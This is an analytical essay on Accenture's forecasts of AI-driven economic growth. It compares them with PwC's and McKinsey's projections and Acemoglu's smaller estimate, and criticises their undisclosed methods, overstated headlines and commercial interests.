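# Accenture's forecasts of economic growth from AI: comparison, criticism and results so far

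## What did Accenture forecast, and how did it get its numbers?

Accenture, a large consulting and technology-services firm, published several projections between 2016 and 2024 of how much artificial intelligence (AI) would add to economic output. The two best known were announced in 2016 and 2024. The first was that AI would double annual growth rates in 12 developed economies by 2035. The second was that generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code, would add $10.3 trillion in value by 2038. The consultancies PwC and McKinsey published totals of a similar size. All these figures depend on the assumptions behind them.

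Each projection compares two paths. The baseline is the path the modellers expect the economy to follow without the AI effect, and the second path adds that effect. Accenture's 2016 figures are in gross value added (GVA), the value of output minus the inputs used up in making it, which is close to GDP. Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. To explain where growth comes from, economists usually split it into three parts:

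growth of output = (labour's share × growth of labour) + (capital's share × growth of capital) + growth of TFP

Labour and capital are the traditional factors of production, or basic inputs. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth not explained by increases in either, and it normally includes the gains from better technology.

A technology can make an economy larger without permanently making it grow faster. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as an example. Productivity growth rose while the bulb was spreading and then fell back, but output per hour stayed higher. The level effect is how much larger the economy is in a given year than in the baseline. Faster growth compounds into a level effect over time. Syverson (2026) calculates that annual productivity growth of 2.2 percent instead of 1.5 leaves GDP per head 7 percent higher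 after a decade. Accenture projected a level effect five times that size for the United States by 2035.

### The 2016 model

That projection comes from *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, by Mark Purdy and Paul Daugherty, which Accenture released in September 2016. Purdy ran economic research at Accenture's in-house institute, and Daugherty was the firm's chief technology officer. An outside consultancy provided modelling and advice on measuring output and productivity, according to Frontier Economics' *The scope and potential economic impact of artificial intelligence*. The sample covered 12 countries that together produced more than half of the world's output.

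Purdy and Daugherty started from a growth model by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They cited no particular paper, but their description of labour as a continuum of tasks, each open to a person or a machine, fits Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. The simplest version of Hanson's model reduces to one formula for steady growth:

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

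Here a is the growth of general technology (1 percent a year), h is the growth of the human population (1.5 percent) and p is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35 percent a year, which halves them every two years). The weights α, β and γ measure how much human labour, ordinary capital and computers each matter to output, and Hanson set them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. The formula gives growth of 4.3 percent a year. Once machines can fully substitute for people, labour's weight shifts to computers, so α drops to zero, γ rises to 0.27 and growth jumps to 45 percent a year. Most of the jump arises because labour, an input that used to grow slowly, can now be supplied by machines that factories make at ever lower cost.

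Accenture's result, a rise of about two percentage points in the US, is modest by comparison. Purdy and Daugherty reached it by limiting how much work AI takes on. They took their estimates of task exposure, the share of work tasks that AI could perform, from a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of how susceptible jobs are to computerisation. They aggregated those estimates by industry and country, allowing for each country's mix of occupations, and then assumed that by 2035 AI would reach 50 percent of its technological potential. They called this uptake reasonable for the period but cited no evidence for it.

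They also assumed constant employment in the long run, so people whose tasks go to machines find other work and the machines' output adds to what people produce. The published figures reflect this assumption. Each country's GVA gain, as a percentage of its baseline GVA, matches its projected gain in labour productivity to the nearest percent, because the number of workers is the same with or without AI.

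The last adjustment was an index of "national absorptive capacity", a score for how ready a country is to use new technology. It covers factors such as communications infrastructure, regulation and digital investment, and rates every country against the top performer, the United States. Purdy and Daugherty took the index from an earlier Accenture report on the industrial internet. They wrote that differences between countries depend mainly on the ability to spread new technology through the economy. The country ranking is therefore a weak finding, because a low readiness score lowers the calculated gain.

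In the model, the baseline GVA of the United States in 2035 is $23,835 billion. AI raises it by $8,305 billion, or about 35 percent, to $32,140 billion. Of that gain, $4,036 billion comes from what Accenture called intelligent automation, meaning machines that do work themselves. Another $3,372 billion comes from augmentation, where AI makes existing workers and equipment more productive. The remaining $897 billion comes from higher TFP as innovations spread through the economy.

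The forecast depends heavily on the uptake figure. If the automation and augmentation gains scale in proportion to uptake (Accenture published no test of this), an uptake of 25 percent instead of 50 would cut the US level effect from 35 percent to about 19 percent.

### Is AI a new factor of production?

Purdy and Daugherty also published a version of the US calculation in which AI, like earlier technologies, only raises TFP. In that version the gain is $897 billion, which makes the economy less than 4 percent larger than the baseline. The other $7,408 billion, 89 percent of the total, comes from adding AI to the growth model as a factor of production beside labour and capital.

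They justified this by arguing that AI is a hybrid of labour and capital. It can replicate people's work at greater scale and speed, and it can take the physical form of capital, such as a robot. Unlike ordinary machines, which wear out, AI systems improve as they learn. They wrote that electricity, railways and IT raised productivity dramatically but "did not create entirely new workforces".

The historical claim is open to dispute. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) model AI as the latest form of automation, a process more than 200 years old in which electricity, combustion engines and semiconductors each automated tasks. Past automation contributed to the growth rates that economists use to set a baseline. If AI continues that process, the baseline may already include some of its effect, and adding a separate factor for AI risks counting that effect twice.

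The report's logic is also flawed, because classifying AI as a new factor of production does not change how much the economy produces. An accountant can book a program that reviews contracts as capital, labour or something new without affecting output. Output depends on how much work the program does, what it costs, and what the lawyers do with the time it frees. Purdy and Daugherty settled the last of these by assuming constant employment, and much of the effect that the report attributes to the new factor depends on that assumption.

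Still, the idea has some merit. If firms can copy workers as cheaply as software, labour stops being scarce, and Hanson's formula gives a sense of how large the effect could be. But in Hanson's account, computers add little to growth while they do few jobs, and growth accelerates sharply only when they do most of them. An economy at half of AI's potential could be almost anywhere between those two states. Aghion, Jones and Jones add another constraint, drawn from William Baumol's work on "cost disease". Essential tasks that are hard to improve may limit growth, however good machines become at the rest. Accenture's published method doesn't show how its model treats such tasks.

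*Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of growth theory, says that Accenture's review came closest among the consultancies' to treating AI as transformative. But the consultancies' reviews were all cautious compared with some models in the survey, in which growth accelerates without limit.

### The headlines against the tables

Accenture's *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate* (2016), the press release for the study, claimed in its headline that AI was poised to double growth in 12 economies and raise labour productivity by as much as 40 percent. The country figures below come from the main report, Accenture's *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, and a companion set of charts with the same title. Dividing the growth rates gives the percentage gains and the multiples in the last column.

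| Country | Baseline GVA, 2035 ($bn) | Gain from AI ($bn) | Level effect (%) | Baseline growth (%) | Growth with AI (%) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 576 | 214 | 37 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Finland | 288 | 104 | 36 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| United States | 23,835 | 8,305 | 35 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Japan | 6,059 | 2,068 | 34 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Austria | 458 | 137 | 30 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
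| Germany | 3,735 | 1,079 | 29 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Netherlands | 1,149 | 311 | 27 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| United Kingdom | 3,206 | 814 | 25 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| France | 3,012 | 589 | 20 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Belgium | 550 | 93 | 17 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Italy | 1,930 | 227 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Spain | 1,674 | 189 | 11 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

In Accenture's forecasts, growth roughly doubles in six of the 12 countries. It does not double in the United Kingdom or the United States, which accounts for more than half of the combined baseline. When the countries are weighted by size, growth rises from about 2.0 to 3.8 percent, so "double" slightly overstates the increase for the group and is wrong for half the countries. Japan's growth triples as much because its baseline is only 0.8 percent as because of AI.

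Accenture's forecast productivity gains range from 11 percent in Spain to 37 percent in Sweden, so no country reaches 40 percent. The rounded figure spread anyway. The World Economic Forum's *These are the countries where AI is aiding productivity the most* opens by saying that labour productivity in developed countries can increase by 40 percent, without the "up to", and gives 37 percent for Sweden a few lines later.

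The growth rates and the dollar gains are also harder to reconcile than the headlines suggest. For the US economy to be 35 percent larger than its baseline in 2035, AI has to add an average of about 1.6 percentage points of growth a year from 2016 onwards. If the extra growth rose evenly from zero in 2016 to two points in 2035, the economy would be only about 20 percent larger. The projection therefore implies that growth accelerates sharply well before 2035. Accenture did not publish the year-by-year path, so readers can't check the projection against each year's actual growth.

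### Later versions of the same model

In June 2017, Accenture's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Increase Corporate Profitability in 16 Industries* divided the gain by industry. It forecast $14 trillion of additional GVA in 2035, profits 38 percent higher on average, and growth up by a weighted average of 1.7 percentage points. Information and communication, manufacturing, and financial services accounted for $6 trillion of the total. The GVA and growth figures match the 2016 forecast, whose gains for 12 countries sum to $14,130 billion and whose weighted rise in growth is also 1.7 points, so they are not separate evidence for it. The industry study added the split between sectors and the profit figures.

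A month later Accenture and Frontier extended the model to 33 economies that together produce more than 80 percent of world output. The Nation Thailand's *AI could 'double Singapore growth rate' by 2035* reported the forecast that Singapore would grow by 5.4 percent instead of 3.2 percent, and that its labour productivity would be 41 percent higher, the largest gain of any developed economy.

In January 2018, a separate projection set a much nearer date. Accenture (2018) estimated that businesses could raise revenues by 38 percent and employment by 10 percent by 2022 if they matched the top performers' investment in AI and in collaboration between people and machines. The employment figure seems inconsistent with Accenture's growth model, which holds employment constant.

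### The 2024 generative AI scenarios

After ChatGPT appeared, Accenture built a different model. *Work, workforce, workers* (2024), by Daugherty and Ellyn Shook, then the firm's head of human resources, gives the results for 22 countries, this time including China, India and Brazil. Their team took lists of the tasks that make up each occupation, picked out those that involve language, and sorted them by whether a language model could do them with little human involvement (automation) or would need more (augmentation). The team estimated that generative AI could affect 44 percent of working hours in the United States, 47 percent in the United Kingdom and 31 percent in India.

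To turn hours into output, the team took estimates of time saved from the economic literature, according to the firm's Asia-Pacific release on Scoop, *Responsible Gen AI Adoption Could Add An Extra Of 4.5 Trillion*. They used machine learning on past job changes to predict where displaced workers would go. They then simulated GDP from 2023 to 2038 under three scenarios and compared each with a baseline from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. In every scenario, adoption follows an S-shaped curve and is half complete midway through the adoption period.

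| Scenario | What companies aim for | Full adoption | GDP above baseline, 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Cutting costs, with many workers displaced | 5 years | +$7.6 trillion |
| People-centric | Augmenting work and innovating, with few displaced | 10 years | +$17.9 trillion |
| Cautious | Avoiding risk and displacement | 15 years | +$13.5 trillion |

The $10.3 trillion is the difference between the best scenario for adopting generative AI, which adds $17.9 trillion over the baseline, and the worst, which adds $7.6 trillion. The best scenario adds $4.4 trillion more than the one in which companies are cautious. Shook and Daugherty label the $10.3 trillion gap on their chart, but in their summary they write that firms can "unlock" more than $10.3 trillion in additional value through responsible adoption at scale, without mentioning the $7.6 trillion starting point. Anyone who sees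 only the summary, or an article that repeats it, will naturally take the figure for the gain over having no generative AI.

The gap must come mostly from the displacement and innovation settings rather than speed of adoption, since the fastest adopters gain least and the slowest come second. In the aggressive scenario, displaced workers move into jobs just as exposed as the ones they lost, and unemployment rises. In the people-centric scenario, companies retrain them, as Accenture advises its clients to do. The 2016 model assumed that employment was fixed. The 2024 model improves on this by making the treatment of displaced workers one of the main differences between good and poor outcomes, but its headline number therefore depends heavily on how well the modellers think retraining works.

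The firm's British study handled the distinction better. Accenture's *UK Has Potential to Nearly Double Economic Growth* (2024) gave the full gain over the baseline as £736 billion, or 23 percent of GDP, by 2038. Both it and the underlying report, Accenture's *Generating growth* (2024), give a separate figure of £485 billion for the part at risk without a people-centric approach. Growth rises from 1.6 percent a year to 3 percent, and over 15 years that difference does compound to 23 percent.

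AI adds 1.4 percentage points to UK growth in both the 2016 and 2024 studies, but the 2024 study uses a lower baseline. As a result, its growth forecast with generative AI is only half a point above the 2.5 percent that Accenture forecast in 2016 for growth without AI. For the United States, the estimated boost to the size of the economy fell by about half, from 35 percent in 2035 to 18 percent in 2038. The later model covers only generative AI, so the estimates are not strictly comparable.

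### What Accenture left out

Neither the 2016 nor the 2024 report includes an equation. The two-page appendix to the 2016 report gives one numerical assumption, the 50 percent uptake. It omits task exposure figures by country, scores on the absorptive capacity index, and a value for how strongly AI's work feeds into output. It explains how the modellers estimated the tasks that machines take over, but not how they calculated augmentation, which supplies 41 percent of the US gain. The 2024 report gives more detail on its scenarios and adoption times, and publishes exposure by country and industry. It omits the figures that produce the $10.3 trillion, which are the time saved per task, the displacement rates and the odds of finding a new job.

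Neither forecast gives an error range. The three scenarios from 2024 are no substitute, because they vary how companies behave but not how powerful the technology is, and all three end well above the baseline. The inputs are also uncertain. The World Economic Forum's *Global Economic Futures* (2025), produced with Accenture, acknowledges that the "rate of adoption and level of impact" of new technologies "remain uncertain". Accenture's *Generating impact*, a 2026 follow-up on Britain, raised its estimate of task exposure, the share of working hours that AI could enable, from 47 to 82 percent, mainly because AI agents can now carry out multi-step work. Without the equations, nobody outside the firm can tell how much a change of that size affects projected GDP.

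Accenture's rival Boston Consulting Group has published more than this about its own model. Its *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* describes a UK model that multiplies three terms for each sector: the productivity gain per worker, task exposure, and the change in the share of firms using AI. A reader who thinks one of the three is too high can put in a lower number and see how the total changes.

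## How do PwC's and McKinsey's estimates compare, and do the firms' commercial interests matter?

In June 2017, nine months after Accenture's study, the accounting and consulting firm PwC projected that AI could make world GDP up to 14 percent larger in 2030, a gain of up to $15.7 trillion. In September 2018 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, put the gain by 2030 at about $13 trillion. The totals are similar, but the firms counted different kinds of gain and compared them with different starting points.

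### PwC's simulation

PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), the technical report behind the estimate, describes a computable general equilibrium model. This kind of model simulates trade between households, firms and governments, with prices adjusting until supply matches demand in every market. Economists enter a change, such as higher productivity in Chinese factories, and the model calculates the effects on wages, prices, trade and output in each region. It can capture knock-on effects that a single-country growth model can't, but economists still have to estimate the initial change separately.

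PwC estimated two such changes. For productivity, its economists used data from 1997 to 2015 to estimate how much output per hour rose when an industry acquired more AI-related equipment per worker. They combined this with an earlier PwC study of automation, and assumed that firms would automate every job with at least a 70 percent chance of automation by 2030. For consumers, PwC's specialists and the German research organisation Fraunhofer rated nearly 300 uses of AI by how much each would improve a product, tailor it to the buyer or save the buyer time. PwC's economists then converted the ratings into percentages. For product quality, they found little relevant research and used their own judgement.

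PwC's baseline for world GDP in 2030 is $114 trillion. Of the $15.7 trillion that PwC expects AI to add, $9.1 trillion, or 58 percent, comes from the consumer side. Better products raise demand directly by a small amount, but most of the consumer gain arises because higher profits attract new firms, competition pushes prices down, and people can afford to buy more. PwC noted that this assumes new firms can enter markets as easily as they do today. If established companies keep their data to themselves, much of the consumer gain may not appear, and PwC did not test how much would be lost.

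It did run three other tests. If the world reaches the projected 2030 level of adoption only in 2040, the gain in 2030 falls to $11.2 trillion. With a later and steeper adoption curve, the gain is $14.2 trillion. If consumers value the improvements in product quality 35 percent less, it is $15.2 trillion.

PwC took the results as support for its "strong confidence" in the estimate. That support is weak, because no test varied the estimated effect of AI on productivity, the automation forecast or the expert ratings. PwC's reason for not varying them was that they came from respected data and sound methods.

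### McKinsey's simulation

The McKinsey Global Institute's *Notes from the AI frontier* starts with how companies behave, drawing partly on the institute's own surveys. It simulates how quickly companies would adopt five kinds of AI: computer vision, natural language, virtual assistants, advanced machine learning, and software that automates routine office tasks. In the average simulation, about 70 percent of companies have adopted at least one by 2030, but fewer than half use all five throughout the business. The institute described this pace as relatively fast, at the high end of adoption rates for other technologies.

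AI affects output through seven channels in the simulation. Three operate inside firms, where AI helps workers do more, replaces some of them and leads to new products. The others are larger international flows, the reinvestment of new wealth, the cost of the transition, and harm to people who lose out. The gross gain is 26 percent, and costs reduce it to 16 percent. Accenture's 2016 model, which held employment constant, did not deduct comparable costs.

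McKinsey's 16 percent is relative to the economy of 2018, so it looks larger than it would on PwC's scale. The same $13 trillion is only 11 percent of PwC's 2030 baseline of $114 trillion. McKinsey also equated its gain with 1.2 percent of additional growth a year, but the two figures match only if the economy would not otherwise grow. If the world economy grew 1.2 points faster for 12 years, it would end up about 15 percent, or $17 trillion, above PwC's baseline. A gain of $13 trillion implies about 0.9 points a year.

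The institute's full discussion paper warned that the figures were an upper bound and not forecasts. Its web summary omits both warnings and calls the analysis "a guide to the potential economic impact of AI". The summary does caution that AI's contribution to growth could be three or more times higher by 2030 than in the first five years, so a slow start would not prove that the effect is limited. That is reasonable for a technology with an S-shaped adoption curve, but it also means that weak productivity figures in the early 2020s are little evidence against the projection.

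### The newer estimates

McKinsey published new estimates after ChatGPT appeared. *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) put the value of 63 business uses of the technology at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. It also estimated that generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth through 2040, depending on how fast firms adopt it and what workers do with the time they save.

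In 2025 PwC replaced its single central estimate with three scenarios, in which AI adds 15, 8 or 1 percentage points to the world's cumulative growth by 2035, depending on how responsibly companies and governments use it. Most of the spread seems to come from different assumptions about productivity. In its *Value in motion* methodology, PwC assumed that adopting AI raises productivity by 33 percent in the best scenario, 17 percent in the middle one and 1 percent in the worst. The first two growth results are each a little under half the assumed productivity gain. The scenarios also differ in other ways, such as whether people get 12, ten or eight new tasks for every ten that AI takes over.

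PwC based that assumption on published research into firms that use AI. Other parts of the model are rougher. The modellers rated the strength of links, such as the one between public trust and AI investment, in T-shirt sizes from extra small to extra large, with each size twice as strong as the one below.

For its new baseline, PwC took a standard projection of world growth that already included some progress in AI, and cut the projected growth by a fifth to avoid counting that progress twice. That fraction came from a 2011 study of the internet by James Manyika and Charles Roxburgh of McKinsey. If the world economy would otherwise grow by 3 percent a year, the cut removes about 9 points of cumulative growth by 2035. More than half of the best scenario's 15 points would then only restore growth already in the standard projection, and the middle scenario's 8 points would roughly cancel the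 cut.

### The projections on one scale

A level effect converts into extra growth a year by a simple formula:

extra growth = (1 + level effect)^(1 / number of years) − 1

Accenture's 35 percent for the United States over 19 years is equivalent to 1.6 percentage points a year. PwC's 14.5 percent for North America over 13 years is equivalent to 1.0, and McKinsey's 16 percent for the world over 12 years to 1.2. The table uses the same formula for the other projections, except for McKinsey's 2023 study, where the formula is applied in reverse to the published growth range.

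| Projection | Region | Period | Compared with | Level effect (%) | Extra growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, 2016 | United States | 2016–2035 | Baseline in 2035 | 35 | 1.6 |
| PwC, 2017 | North America | 2017–2030 | Baseline in 2030 | 14.5 | 1.0 |
| PwC, 2017 | China | 2017–2030 | Baseline in 2030 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| PwC, 2017 | World | 2017–2030 | Baseline in 2030 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
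| McKinsey, 2018 | World | 2018–2030 | Economy of 2018 | 16 | 1.2 |
| McKinsey, 2023 (generative AI) | World | 2023–2040 | Baseline in 2040 | 2 to 11 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Accenture, 2024 (generative AI) | United States | 2023–2038 | Baseline in 2038 | 18 | 1.1 |
| Accenture, 2024 (generative AI) | United Kingdom | 2023–2038 | Baseline in 2038 | 23 | 1.4 |
| PwC, 2025 | World | 2023–2035 | Economy of 2023 | 15, 8 or 1 | 1.2, 0.6 or 0.1 |

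On this scale, Accenture's 2016 forecast for the United States is about 50 percent higher than PwC's for North America. In its technical report, PwC compared its work with Accenture's and with an earlier McKinsey study of automation, from January 2017. Only Accenture expected AI to lift long-run growth above existing forecasts. PwC expected AI to raise the level of GDP permanently, but the extra growth to fade once the changes had worked through the economy. In the 2017 study, McKinsey attributed 0.8 to 1.4 percent of annual growth over 50 years to automation, but did not say whether this was in addition to the growth economists already expected.

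The gap is wider when the comparison covers only production, which is all that Accenture modelled. PwC estimated a productivity gain of 6.7 percent of GDP for North America, while Accenture estimated 35 percent for the United States. Accenture's forecast covers five more years, but that can't explain a fivefold difference. Much of the difference comes from augmentation, which PwC put at 0.8 percent of GDP and Accenture, using a method it didn't disclose, put at 14.1 percent.

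Wladawsky-Berger (2018), a technology writer and former IBM executive, found it noteworthy that PwC and McKinsey reached similar growth estimates from different data and methods. But the firms measured different things, so the agreement is at least partly a coincidence and is weaker evidence for the estimates. Without the consumer side, PwC's global gain is $6.6 trillion, about half of McKinsey's total. That comparison isn't exact either, because McKinsey also counted new products.

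### What the firms have to gain

All three firms sell advice on AI. Accenture's *AI Insight Forum* (2023), a written statement to a US Senate forum on AI and work, described the firm as "the top partner of most of the leading technology and AI companies". Accenture was then investing $3 billion in its data and AI business and planned to double that business's workforce to 80,000. Shook and Daugherty, both Accenture executives, wrote in their 2024 report that the firm had already worked on more than 700 generative AI projects for clients. Accenture's *Making Reinvention Real with Gen AI*, a follow-up on the firm's advice to companies, drew on more than 2,000 such projects.

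PwC was equally open about its interest. In its technical report, it calls AI "the greatest commercial opportunity in our economy", and the report ends with an offer of consultations and a list of contacts. McKinsey's partners fund the McKinsey Global Institute. No client pays for a particular result, but McKinsey benefits when companies take AI seriously.

A commercial interest like this can affect a study without anyone altering a calculation, by influencing which questions the firm asks and which answer it puts in the headline. Accenture's and McKinsey's estimates would both help a consultant persuade a hesitant client. Accenture's $10.3 trillion is its estimate of the difference between adopting generative AI well and adopting it badly, and Accenture sells help with adopting it well. Accenture (2024), the press release for its British study, follows the growth projection with advice to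 invest in technology, retrain staff and keep reinventing the company. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that companies that absorb AI early could double their cash flow by 2030, while those that don't adopt it could lose about 20 percent.

The best-known evidence on whether such interests push forecasts upwards comes from stock analysts, some of whom work for banks that earn fees from the companies they cover. Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols (1998) compared these analysts with others who had no such ties. The analysts with ties gave more favourable recommendations and higher long-term growth forecasts, but their near-term earnings forecasts, which investors can check within months, were not generally higher. AI projections for 2030 or 2035 are closer to the long-term growth forecasts, although consultancies and investment banks differ in many ways.

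One AI forecast is also a counterexample. Facebook paid for a study of AI's economic effects that the consultancy Analysis Group published in 2016. Facebook had as much reason as any consultancy to want a large number, but according to PwC, the study estimated a total of only $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion over ten years.

Some of PwC's choices lowered its estimate. It assumed no adoption of AI in a "rest of world" region that included India, because it lacked data, and it left out technologies that nobody had conceived of by 2017. PwC also published far more of its method than Accenture did, used a model developed by the economist Adam Blake, and worked with Fraunhofer on the ratings. So PwC's commercial interest is a reason to check its assumptions closely and be wary of the headline figure, but it does not show that the estimate is too high.

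### How the caveats fell away

The firms themselves dropped some qualifications from their figures. PwC's main finding is that AI could make global GDP "up to" 14 percent higher, but in the same report's table comparing its study with Accenture's and McKinsey's, PwC writes that GDP "will be 14% higher in 2030 as a result of AI". PwC also explained that its results assume no other shocks to the economy and that readers should treat them as the potential size of a prize, but a headline with a single dollar figure leaves out both points.

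In its 2023 Senate statement, Accenture said that AI could add $8 trillion to the US economy and raise productivity by as much as 40 percent. It gave no date for either figure, and a footnote cites the 2016 press release. The next sentence is about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and most of the statement is about generative AI, so a senator could easily conclude that the figures describe what generative AI will do. They come from a model that Accenture built six years before ChatGPT. The $8 trillion is a gain for the year 2035, and the productivity result for the US was 35 percent, not 40.

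The statement also called for government action, including more research funding and a national data policy. Some of those policies may be sensible, but the forecast makes the case for them look stronger than its assumptions justify.

McKinsey's simulation also reached officials through ITU (2018), an issue paper from the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The paper uses the simulation to assess AI's effect on the world economy and acknowledges McKinsey's help. It presents AI as a way to speed up progress towards the UN's development goals. A reader who sees the estimate in both places might count the UN as a second source, although both rely on the same simulation.

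### What peer review would have checked

The firms announced all of these projections without first submitting them to academic peer review, in which a journal sends a study to independent specialists who can demand changes or advise against publication. PwC disclosed enough of its work for readers to see what reviewers would probably have questioned.

No data series for AI use went back far enough, so PwC used the stock of software, databases, computer hardware and machinery as its measure of AI. Its estimates therefore describe how productivity changed when industries bought more of these assets between 1997 and 2015. They apply to AI only if AI affects productivity in the same way.

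The estimates are also surprisingly large. PwC found that 1 percent more of this equipment per worker raised labour productivity by 0.51 percent in North America and 0.94 percent in China. In standard growth accounting, the effect of extra capital on output equals capital's share of income, which is usually between a third and a half for all capital. Software and machinery are only part of that capital, so their effect should be smaller. They may bring benefits that the standard method misses. But companies also tend to buy equipment in good years, when output per hour is rising anyway, and the regression estimates could include some of that rise. Removing each industry's long-run trend, as PwC did, doesn't solve this problem.

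Reviewers would also have asked about the thin data. Each region is represented by one country, and the estimate for Latin America rests on 12 observations from Argentina. The main results give an effect of 0.50 for developed Asia, while the appendix gives 0.83 for South Korea, the country that represents that region.

PwC used every positive estimate, including those that were not statistically significant, meaning that the data could not rule out an effect of zero. The projection's largest dollar gain, $2.5 trillion in Chinese manufacturing and construction, depends partly on one of these. PwC argued that an uncertain estimate is still the best one available and that an effect of exactly zero is implausible. That is fair, but the uncertainty should then carry through to the total, and PwC published no error range for the $15.7 trillion. It also replaced negative estimates with zero, which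 could only raise the total, but the effect was small because only two industry estimates were negative and both were small.

A reviewer could have required tests of all these choices, but could not have checked how many companies would use AI in 2030 or whether new firms would be free to compete. Peer review also would not have stopped anyone from dropping "up to" in press releases, which journals don't control.

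Peer-reviewed research can also be wrong. For its 2025 scenarios, PwC reduced the baseline by 6.8 percent of GDP to allow for climate damage, based on a 2024 paper in *Nature*. The journal later retracted the paper, after other economists used its public data to show that the result depended heavily on faulty figures for Uzbekistan. PwC wrote in December 2025 that it would follow the authors' revisions while it considered whether to change its own numbers. Outsiders could check PwC's 2017 regressions in a similar way, since most of the data came from public databases, but they could not check Accenture's equations, which are unpublished.

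## Why did Daron Acemoglu expect far smaller gains, and who disagrees?

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects AI to raise total factor productivity by less than 1 percent over ten years. He released a draft of the calculation in April 2024, and the journal *Economic Policy* published the final version as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). Acemoglu was responding to forecasts by Goldman Sachs and McKinsey and did not single out Accenture, but readers can still use his method to see which assumptions make Accenture's 2016 forecast so large.

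### The calculation

Acemoglu used a version of Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose that one kind of work accounts for 5 percent of an economy's costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper. By the theorem, the economy can then produce about 0.5 percent more with the same resources. Applied to AI, this becomes:

TFP gain = share of GDP from tasks that AI affects × average cost saving in those tasks

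For the first term, Acemoglu started from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which implies that tasks exposed to AI produce about 20 percent of GDP. Firms won't find it worthwhile to use AI on all of them. Maja Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that US firms could profitably automate 23 percent of the tasks computer vision could do. Acemoglu applied that share to all exposed tasks, which leaves 4.6 percent of GDP.

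For the second term, he averaged the results of two experiments. AI made customer-service staff 14 percent more productive and people doing professional writing tasks 40 percent more productive, so he assumed a 27 percent saving in labour costs. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of exposed tasks, which reduces the overall saving to 14.4 percent.

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

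Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because both experiments covered work that AI learns easily. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and there is often no objective measure of success for a model to learn from. Allowing for smaller savings in those tasks cuts the ten-year TFP gain to 0.53 percent. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest in new equipment. Acemoglu put the GDP gain at about 0.9 to 1.6 percent, depending on how much they invest.

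Acemoglu's estimate of the GDP gain works out at between 0.09 and 0.16 percentage points a year. Accenture's 2016 forecast for the United States is equivalent to 1.6 points a year, at least ten times as much.

### Where Accenture's assumptions differ

Acemoglu's estimated TFP gain rises from 0.66 to 1.4 percent if Accenture's uptake figure of 50 percent replaces the 23 percent he used. Frey and Osborne, whose work Accenture used for its exposure estimates, rated 47 percent of American jobs as highly susceptible to computerisation. Using that figure for exposure as well raises the gain to 3.4 percent. If investment responded in the same proportion as in Acemoglu's estimate, GDP would be roughly 5 to 8 percent higher.

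Accenture forecast 35 percent. The rest of the gap must come mainly from how much AI saves on each task, which Accenture did not disclose, and from Accenture's treatment of AI as a new factor of production. Acemoglu counts only what AI saves. If a system does $100 worth of work for $73, the economy gains $27. Accenture held employment constant and so counted the machines' whole output, which can produce a large gain even when the machines are barely cheaper than the people they replace.

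Accenture's TFP-only version is much closer to Acemoglu's forecast, at about 0.2 percentage points a year for the United States. That is still three times his figure, but different assumptions about exposure and uptake could easily account for a difference of that size.

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, expects AI's effect on productivity to be disappointing because AI creates a bottleneck that personal computers and the internet largely avoided.

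### How much depends on the inputs

Acemoglu's formula multiplies its inputs, so moderate changes to each produce a large change in the result. Doubling the exposed share, the profitable share and the saving raises the gain eightfold, to about 5.3 percent.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, changed the same three inputs and got an even larger increase. Their main estimate is 0.68 points of extra TFP growth a year, ten times Acemoglu's. Their range runs from 0.07 to 1.24 points, with his result at the bottom.

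Their best argument is against the 23 percent figure, which Svanberg and colleagues estimated for computer vision alone. Acemoglu's use of it implies that AI gets no cheaper for a decade. The share that is profitable to automate reaches about 50 percent in ten years if computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, and about 80 percent if they halve every year.

Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure of 60 percent is harder to defend. It comes from a study that rated the abilities a job requires instead of its individual tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assumed that the share of GDP would be similar. They also raised the saving to 40 percent, partly by including an experiment in which programmers became 56 percent more productive. Acemoglu had left that experiment out because it tested one narrow task.

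The MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, compares these inputs in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* and lets visitors enter their own. It has since added inputs from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. The institute belongs to the AI developer Anthropic, so its work calls for the same caution as the consultancies' forecasts. The paper describes three scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities.

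| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks (%) | 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Share of those on which firms use AI (%) | 23 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Productivity gain per task (%) | 27 | 40 | 35 | 57 | 123 |
| Labour share (%) | 53.5 | 57 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
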